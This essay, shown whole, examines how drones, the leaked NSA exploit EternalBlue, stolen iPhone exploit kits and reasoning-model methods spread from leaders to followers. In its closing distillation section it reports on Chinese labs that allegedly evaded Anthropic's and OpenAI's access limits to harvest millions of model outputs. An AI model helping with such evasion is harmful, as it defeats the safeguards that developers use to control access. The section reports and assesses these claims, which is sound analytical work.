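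He makes a similar argument about AI. American forces used language models to help choose targets in Iran, probably the first significant use of them in war, but he expects China's military to have equally capable models within months. The country that adopts a tool well should therefore gain more than the one that invents it. He cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. In August 2026 another analysis from the Carnegie Endowment questioned whether the US military could soon put AI into drones and other physical systems. If those doubts are right, American institutions would be as much of an obstacle to adoption as foreign competition, much as Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts.

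### Whether drones still favour the stronger side

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who wrote the study of stealth fighters, and three co-authors argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since the 1960s. Radar and missiles quickly destroy whatever they can detect, and a drone has to survive them like any other aircraft. It needs jamming to blind enemy radar, other forces to attack air defences, and trained people to coordinate them, all of which rich, skilled militaries have more of.

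They tested the idea on three wars that enthusiasts had cited as proof of a drone revolution, in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over in 2020. In Libya, the government in Tripoli received 12 TB2 drones from Turkey in mid-2019. The United Arab Emirates had supplied its opponent, the Libyan National Army, with Russian-made air defences. Within a few months the army had destroyed so many of the government's drones, in the air and on the runway, that their strikes stopped. In November 2019 Turkey added anti-aircraft missiles, a powerful jammer and skilled operators. With this help the government resumed its strikes and ended the siege of Tripoli, but it kept losing aircraft, and by mid-2020 it had lost 22 of its 24 drones. Foreigners made, supplied and flew every drone on both sides, so buying the aircraft had not given either Libyan army the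 ability to use them.

The war in Nagorno-Karabakh is weaker evidence for drone enthusiasts than it first looked. Azerbaijani drones destroyed many Armenian tanks, but Azerbaijan was already the stronger side and had Turkish help. Armenia had also placed its air defences in exposed positions and moved troops in daylight without cover. The decisive fight was for the town of Shusha, which about 400 Azerbaijani special forces reached on foot after five days in the mountains. Fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour that day.

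The article covered only medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly for many hours. Its findings about them have held up well. In July 2022, Calcara and colleagues could already point to the difficulties these drones were having in Ukraine. Ukrainian TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, but became much less useful over the front once Russia had organised its air defences.

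Small and one-way drones are harder to fit into the argument, because they are cheap enough to lose. The Libyan government had so few large drones in 2019 that its early losses halted its strikes. But an army that loses 22 of 24 first-person-view drones has spent perhaps the price of a car, and the other two may have destroyed a tank. Air defences can shoot down nearly all such weapons and still run out of missiles. Calcara and colleagues expected modern war to become more demanding and expensive, which was right for the defenders in the Gulf but less so for those launching Shaheds at them.

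Events since 2022 offer mixed evidence on whether drones help the weaker side. In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Pettyjohn (2024) concluded that drones would not decide the war there. Drone production has grown enormously since then, and the constant presence of drones makes it hard for either army to mass its forces, which has helped Ukraine hold off a larger army. But Russia has drones in similar numbers, and Ukraine has not been able to use its own to retake most of its lost territory. The war also supports the claim that skill matters, since both armies have spent years training pilots and changing tactics every few months.

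Iran's drones let it hurt a far stronger opponent at long range for weeks, which its old fighters could not have done, but it still couldn't stop American aircraft from bombing it. *The drone revolution?*, a scholarly review of the debate, finds little middle ground between people who think drones have transformed war and people who think they have changed hardly anything. The record since 2022 mostly supports a position between the two. Cheap drones have made it much easier to do damage, but taking territory or controlling the air still requires the forces that Calcara and colleagues describe.

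Calcara and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only the drones of their time, and more automatic drones could weaken their argument further. They stress the need for skilled operators and the harm that jamming can do. A drone that finds its own target would need less skill from its user and no radio link that could be jammed. Armed groups might gain most from that, since they are usually short of both trained pilots and protection against jammers. Large swarms may instead favour well-organised militaries. Scharre expects that commanders will have to rethink how they give orders when thousands of drones coordinate among themselves.

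## EternalBlue: a US cyber weapon reused by rivals and criminals

Even a cheap drone has to be manufactured, but a hacking tool is only code, so anyone who gets hold of one can copy it without limit. The best-known example, EternalBlue, was an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. It let its user take control of computers running Microsoft Windows. For years the flaw was a "zero-day", meaning that Microsoft did not know about it and had not issued a patch, or update, to fix it.

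The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to former employees cited in Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that one former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". The NSA has not publicly claimed the tool, but the former employees' accounts make the attribution fairly safe. Security researchers had already given the name Equation Group to a very skilled hacking team that they generally believe is part of the NSA.

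### Buckeye's early copy

The NSA had lost exclusive use of some related tools before any of them leaked. The evidence comes from *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec on a group of that name that had spied mainly on American organisations since at least 2009. On 31 March 2016 the group attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. DoublePulsar became public a year later.

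Buckeye broke into computers with its own tool, which relied on two flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Two Equation Group exploits also used one of those flaws, and Buckeye seems to have found the other itself. By September 2016 the group had a much better version of the tool, which also worked on newer Windows releases. Symantec did not find Buckeye using EternalBlue.

Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the American code. It thinks the group may have captured network traffic from an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from it. Symantec found less support for two other explanations, a poorly protected NSA server and a disloyal insider. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing these tools, so it probably had only a few of them, which fits the idea that it got them from an attack. Symantec's press release, published on Scoop as *Buckeye group used Equation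 Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, treats this explanation as established, but the evidence in Symantec's report doesn't establish it.

Symantec does not name the country behind Buckeye. Other researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. US prosecutors charged three alleged members in November 2017 but did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them.

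### From the leak to NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing samples of Equation Group tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Nobody has publicly established who its members were. They had some inside information. They correctly identified a security expert as a former NSA hacker, a job he had never made public, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the theft, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. On 14 April, according to CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team, the Shadow Brokers released a large collection of tools that included EternalBlue.

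Within 18 days of the leak, criminals were using EternalBlue to install software that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The security company Proofpoint found that this had begun by 2 May, and possibly as early as 24 April. Few victims noticed. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread by itself from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017), and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, largely stopped it that day by registering a web address he had found in its code. He did not realise at first that this would stop the program from spreading.

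NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread from Ukraine to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, with support from Britain and several other allies. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, citing code, email accounts and servers that WannaCry's makers shared with earlier North Korean operations. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other attacks. North Korea and Russia deny responsibility, and none of the accused has stood trial, so no court has tested the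 evidence. The attributions are still firm by the standards of cyber attacks, because several governments and many private researchers reached the same conclusions.

The damage estimates are much rougher. Each attack cost billions of dollars, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). The White House put NotPetya's total at $10 billion, and prosecutors said three of its victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. Estimates for WannaCry run from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion, and the British government calculated that it cost the health service £92 million. NotPetya also spread by using passwords it stole from infected computers, so EternalBlue can't account for all of its damage.

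Criminals continued to use EternalBlue for years, but its role in at least one attack is disputed. In 2019 ransomware froze thousands of Baltimore city government computers. Pulse Uganda's *Cities hijacked by tool stolen from the NSA* cited unnamed security experts who called EternalBlue a key component of the attack. A Maryland congressman then said the NSA had told him that it had found no evidence of this.

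### Why code spreads differently

Unlike a missile, which destroys itself when it hits its target, an exploit has to reach the victim's computer in working order, so a victim who records the attack may be able to reconstruct it. Even with wreckage of an American stealth aircraft, China still had to do almost two decades of its own work. Buckeye, by contrast, needed only an intercepted attack and good programmers, if Symantec's preferred explanation is right. Theft is also harder to notice, because the owner of a copied program still has the original, while a stolen warhead would be missing when guards counted the stockpile.

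An exploit is cheap to defend against because one patch can disarm it on every computer that installs the update. But hospitals and factories often delay updates because they can't easily stop their machines, or because some expensive piece of equipment works only with an old version of Windows. Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. It had stopped supporting some older versions, including Windows XP, and released a public patch for them only after WannaCry had begun.

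Attackers know that computer owners are slow to install patches. On 12 March 2019, Microsoft fixed a flaw that Buckeye had exploited, and Symantec found a new copy of the group's break-in tool made 11 days after the fix. Its maker presumably still expected to find unpatched computers.

Later users of EternalBlue didn't have to find a serious flaw in Windows and turn it into a reliable tool. The NSA's costs are secret, so the later users' savings can't be calculated, but the tool itself was free after April 2017. The NSA's lead with this exploit had lasted at least five years, and it ended when the tool became available to everyone on the same day.

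The new users still needed other skills. WannaCry's makers had to write the part that locked files and collected money, and they did it badly. They left in the off switch Hutchins found and collected only about $140,000 in ransom, though the attack did vastly more damage. NotPetya's makers could break into a software company and corrupt its updates, but they couldn't keep the program inside Ukraine, and it infected Russian companies too. Buckeye could find new flaws without help. The leak therefore probably saved the most work for groups least able to write such an exploit themselves.

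### iPhone tools in the hands of thieves

Tools for breaking into iPhones spread in a similar way in 2025, though their first known user was a customer of a commercial surveillance company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 exploits through three sets of users. Google captured parts of the kit in February 2025, in an operation by that customer. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the same code against visitors to certain Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had the whole kit. They put it on fake financial websites and added their own software to steal cryptocurrency.

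Coruna had therefore gone from targeted surveillance to mass theft about ten months after Google first saw it. Google does not know how the kit changed hands, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company iVerify noticed similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from hackers affiliated with the US government. This is weak evidence of who wrote Coruna, because hackers copy one another's code.

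None of the exploits worked on an up-to-date iPhone. The newest system they could attack dated from December 2023, but two years later the criminals still found enough old software to make the effort worthwhile. They still do, according to *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026), an investigation by the advertising-security company Confiant. Between May and November 2026, the investigation linked more than 480 web domains to a campaign that used online advertisements to attack iPhones in over 47 countries. Its operators had not written their exploits, which came from Coruna and a second family called DarkSword. DarkSword may not have been difficult to copy, since iVerify found that one Russian user had left the full code unprotected and easily accessible.

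A criminal case gives a rare indication of what exploits sell for. Peter Williams was a manager at an American defence contractor that made exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted that this had cost his employer $35 million. The broker paid at most about a ninth of that loss, which may differ from what the tools cost to develop.

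According to the US Treasury, the broker, Operation Zero, resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user (Nextgov, *Treasury sanctions Russian firm*, 2026). The Treasury also sanctioned a suspected member of the ransomware gang Trickbot who allegedly worked with the broker. This link could have given criminals access to the tools, but it does not prove that they used them. Neither department's announcement connects the tools with Coruna.

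### Whether to keep a flaw or disclose it

A government that finds a serious flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Long before the leak, NSA officials debated whether the flaw EternalBlue used was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, according to the former employees in the Daily Herald, but the agency kept it.

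Supporters of disclosure point out that a government's citizens and armed forces use the same software as its targets. One former NSA employee feared that a target might discover EternalBlue and turn it on the United States, which would have left the entire Department of Defense vulnerable. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of "stockpiling" flaws that they could not protect and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles, as Fortune reported. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) adds that the NSA seems to have told Microsoft about the flaw only once it could no longer prevent a leak.

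The case for keeping flaws secret is that they produce intelligence a government may have no other way to get. Rival states will not disclose their own flaws in return. Disclosure may also gain little if nobody else would have found the flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days each year. If that rate is constant, outsiders had about a one in four chance of discovering a flaw like EternalBlue during the five years that the NSA used it. But researchers can count only the discoveries that become public. They would have missed Buckeye, which used a flaw from the NSA's collection for a year before anyone disclosed it. AI systems that can find software flaws will probably make it more common for several groups to know of the same one.

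Many WannaCry victims had not installed a patch that was already available, as defenders of secrecy can also point out. Earlier disclosure would still have left fewer computers vulnerable. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, owners would have had years rather than weeks to update, and new versions of Windows would have come without the flaw, though some old computers would have remained vulnerable.

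CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by Richard Danzig, argues that the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates and should plan for that. On that view, officials deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should weigh the chance of a leak and the harm it would do, as well as the risk that someone else will find the flaw. The case for disclosing the flaw EternalBlue exploited was strong by this test, because the NSA had suffered several serious security breaches while it was using the tool and the flaw affected computers all over the world. The case would be much weaker for a flaw in equipment that only a hostile army used.

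The US government already had a procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the risk to the public. In 2015 the NSA said it disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the other 9% were. The White House published the procedure's rules in November 2017, five months after NotPetya. They allow exceptions when the government has promised a supplier or foreign partner not to disclose a flaw, so some exploits it buys from private companies may be exempt.

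## Reasoning models: how followers caught up with OpenAI's o1

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. People could use o1 over the internet, but OpenAI kept the trained model and most of the method to itself, so its rivals, unlike the criminals who used the NSA's EternalBlue program, had no copy to work from. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless released a model with similar test scores about four months later. Other Chinese companies have stayed close behind the American leaders since then, and the US government accuses them of doing so by training their models on American ones.

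### How a reasoning model works

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a model that answers at once spends little more on a hard question than on an easy one. Researchers had known for some years that models did better at mathematics if they first wrote out the intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers train a reasoning model to do this at length. Before answering, it may write thousands of tokens in which it tries a method, checks the result and starts again.

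Much of that training is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and lets it make many attempts. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers.

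OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It also said that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each question. Competitors could therefore learn that the approach worked and that reinforcement learning was central to it. But OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. Like the Smyth Report on the atomic bomb, the announcement confirmed the general method and left out the details.

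### From o1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and released the full version, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights (its trained parameters) and a paper explaining the method.

DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model it had released a few weeks earlier, and trained it on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and an algorithm called GRPO compared each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four of sixteen answers are right and each right answer scores one point. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO then makes the model more likely to produce the right answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones, in proportion to those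 differences. Many earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how well the first should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less computing power. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, so it already had an important part of the method when OpenAI showed what such training could achieve.

The best available estimates are rough, but they suggest that R1 took much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Its "speculative guesstimate" for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which would make the follower-to-leader ratio 0.1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. DeepSeek's often-quoted cost of $5.6 million doesn't help with this comparison, because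 it covers only the final training of V3, not the earlier research.

The lead time is also uncertain. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, but Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, release dates are a poor guide to how quickly competitors learned the method. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, before R1 appeared.

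R1's success encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5. In July 2025 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and Semafor's *Chinese AI startup's low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025) cites commentators who took K2 as proof that R1 was not a fluke. The first version of K2 did not reason at length before answering, so it was evidence of Chinese progress in language models generally rather than in o1's method. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 then scored close to the top American models. According to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, this undermined Western analysts' consensus that Chinese models were at least six months behind.

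Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, so few people own the hardware to run it. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 77.8 on Program Bench, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 77.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 76.8. On DeepSWE, Moonshot's tests put K3 at 67.5, behind Sol at 73.0 and Fable 5 at 70.0. Safeguards on the American models may have lowered some of their scores. Moonshot admitted that K3 was still behind both models overall.

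Outside testers were impressed, though to different degrees. Vals AI ranked K3 second, behind Fable 5 and ahead of Sol, while Artificial Analysis put it level with the earlier GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks may overstate how reliably a model does real work. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) later reported that K3 was weaker at mathematics than the leading models, and that British testers had found it far behind them at hacking.

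A follower can match the leader on a few tests and still be behind overall, so Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models. In April 2026, it still described the lag as roughly constant.

### Innovation and replication

These short lags are surprising because the followers have so much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the better-known Chinese developers, combined. Epoch AI considers three ways for a lab to make up for such a gap. It can find better methods than its richer rivals, replicate theirs, or train on the outputs of their models. Only the first could put it in the lead, but catching up would make it easier to overtake them later. Each method narrows the gap only if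 it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. For example, a new algorithm that makes both labs twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

A shortage of compute may push a lab to innovate. DeepSeek invented the training method GRPO and a way to cut the memory a model needs while it works through a long text. A lab with modest training runs can also take risks on unusual designs, because a failure costs far less than it would in a much larger run. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and AI companies spend most of their compute on such experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer design behind nearly all current language models, also help large models more than small ones.

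Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that if innovation gives any labs an advantage, it may be the richer ones.

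Moonshot's claims for K3 don't contradict this. The company says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model*. If true, that is a large gain for one year, but other developers were improving too. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need ten times the leader's efficiency to match it, and a 2.5-fold improvement on the lab's own previous model isn't enough.

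Replicating a result is cheaper than achieving it first, and labs put more effort into a problem once a rival has solved it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the runners who ran a mile in under four minutes once someone had shown it was possible.

AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is another example. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, unveiled it in late 2020 but described only its general design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without the full details. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, scoring about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%, and by Epoch AI's estimate it used about half the compute.

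Epoch AI doubts that replication can offset a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would be working on something better meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need to know. The richer labs can also copy from their followers, especially from open models, and researchers move between the two groups in both directions.

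### Distillation

Distillation is more promising for a lab with little compute. Followers collect the stronger model's answers and, if they can, its reasoning. Distillation originally meant training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger one gave to every possible answer, but people now use the word for training on the text alone.

DeepSeek demonstrated distillation by using R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, each around 5,000 tokens long, and training several smaller models on them. Four of these were based on Qwen2.5, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives their scores, as reported by Epoch AI. MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than the AIME, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

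| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model kept about nine-tenths of R1's scores. The difference in size between the two is smaller than the table suggests, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Learning from R1 worked much better than large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. When DeepSeek tried that directly on a Qwen model of the same size, it solved only 47% of the AIME problems.

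The smallest model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on the AIME, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would produce. The MATH result alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability the model had captured.

The savings also depend on the test. To match the distilled models' scores by ordinary training, a developer would need several times more compute for GPQA and at least hundreds of times more for MATH. Epoch AI looked for broader evidence and found two examples, both imperfect. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of several techniques behind it. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However,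 the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI judges that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it, and that the three routes together probably aren't enough to close it either. It has little confidence in this guess and doesn't rule out a larger effect. Distilled models can do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. They also seem to need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, so a follower still has to build the systems for that and pay for the compute. The leaders could also keep their best models from the public, leaving followers with weaker ones to learn from.

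### Waiting for training to get cheaper

A lab with little compute would eventually match o1 even if it copied nobody, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to chips that do more calculations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold drop each year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed it could get the same performance for a tenth of the price, which would be a 3.2-fold drop each year.

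As efficiency improves, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. Suppose the leader needs compute C to reach some level, and efficiency improves by a constant factor g each year. After t years, the same level takes C/gᵗ. A follower with a fraction f of the leader's compute must wait until C/gᵗ falls to fC, which takes t = ln(1/f)/ln(g) years.

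The value of g is uncertain. The examples above include the effect of cheaper chips, but a comparison in FLOP should count only better algorithms. For image recognition, Pilz and colleagues cite one study in which the compute required fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. In a later study they cite, it halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Algorithms for language models may improve faster, and reasoning was an unusually large improvement. The next table therefore uses rates of 3, 6 and 16 for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Its last two columns cover the 130 days between o1 and R1.

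| Yearly improvement (g) | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Improvement in 130 days | Part of the tenfold gap still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.5-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.9-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |

DeepSeek took 0.36 years, less than half the shortest of these waits. General progress alone would account for that only if it made training about 640 times as efficient each year. Something else must therefore explain a factor of roughly four to seven. It could be what DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement, training on American models' outputs, DeepSeek's own inventions, or a mixture. Epoch AI's guess that distillation can narrow a gap "several times" is consistent with that factor, but DeepSeek's inventions could also have had an effect that large, so the size of the factor doesn't show how much each contributed.

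Small changes to the inputs could shrink the unexplained part considerably. If o1 took half as much compute as Epoch AI guesses, then DeepSeek had a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and the waits fall to 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 years. If OpenAI also had o1 working six months before the announcement, the true lag was about ten months, and the two faster rates would roughly explain it without help from OpenAI. R1 also matched o1 most closely in mathematics and programming, and matching a model in two fields probably takes less compute than matching it in everything it can do.

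The same progress also helps the leader. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. When training becomes more efficient, a company with ten times the follower's compute can use the improvement to train a better model. By the time the follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader has a more capable model, as OpenAI had with o3. If both sides' compute stays constant, the follower stays the same number of years behind.

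The leaders have also spent more each year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, over twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If a follower's share of the leader's compute falls from a tenth to a twentieth, its wait grows from 2.1 years to 2.7 at the slowest of these rates. Followers catch up fully only on tasks where better models are no longer more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since.

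Staying ahead therefore doesn't stop others from gaining a dangerous ability. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help design a weapon, a follower will eventually reach that level, however far ahead the leader is by then. The lead can still help, because it gives the leader time to prepare and a stronger model to defend with. Pilz and colleagues expect this defense to work better in computer security, where the stronger model can find flaws first, than in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one helped design.

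### Accusations and denials in 2026

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of evading its access limits to train their models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said it had identified each company with high confidence. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The post does not mention R1, which DeepSeek had released thirteen months earlier.

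These numbers are large enough to matter for MiniMax. Epoch AI, using an outside estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, calculates that 10 million exchanges would provide 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to train its small Qwen models. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would provide 1.5 billion tokens, less than half the amount it used for the Qwen models. Those exchanges could have improved a model in a few areas but seem too few to account for most of its abilities, unless DeepSeek collected far more than Anthropic noticed.

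OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In April, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. He argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at detecting and stopping distillation, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Moonshot announced K3 less than three months later, too soon to test that prediction.

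The US government went further on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has made their development much faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

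The dates don't support the advisory's account of R1. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after R1, so they could not have contributed to the original version. These include Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, too late even for the period the agencies give. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those.

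GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list, and DeepSeek could have used them in time to train the original R1. But neither is a reasoning model, and o1 isn't on the list. DeepSeek may well have trained R1 partly on the outputs of American models, but this list doesn't explain how DeepSeek learned to match o1.

The advisory's claims about Moonshot are also hard to assess. It says that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, 37 days before the K3 announcement. Moonshot could have used such data in the last stages of training, but hardly in the preceding months. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so training on it would have required no evasion.

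Later that month Anthropic published much larger counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Z.ai and the phone maker Xiaomi had smaller totals. Together the five companies account for about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly targeted its Opus models. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up.

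Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports American limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in showing that their progress depends on American work. Outsiders can't check its logs. But its numbers are specific and OpenAI has made similar complaints, so several Chinese companies have likely trained on American models on a large scale. The advisory's stronger claim, that distillation is the core of their work, is less consistent with the money that MiniMax and Z.ai spend on experiments and with R1, since DeepSeek published one of R1's main ingredients before o1 existed. On present evidence, distillation probably explains more about the Chinese models of 2026 than about the original R1.

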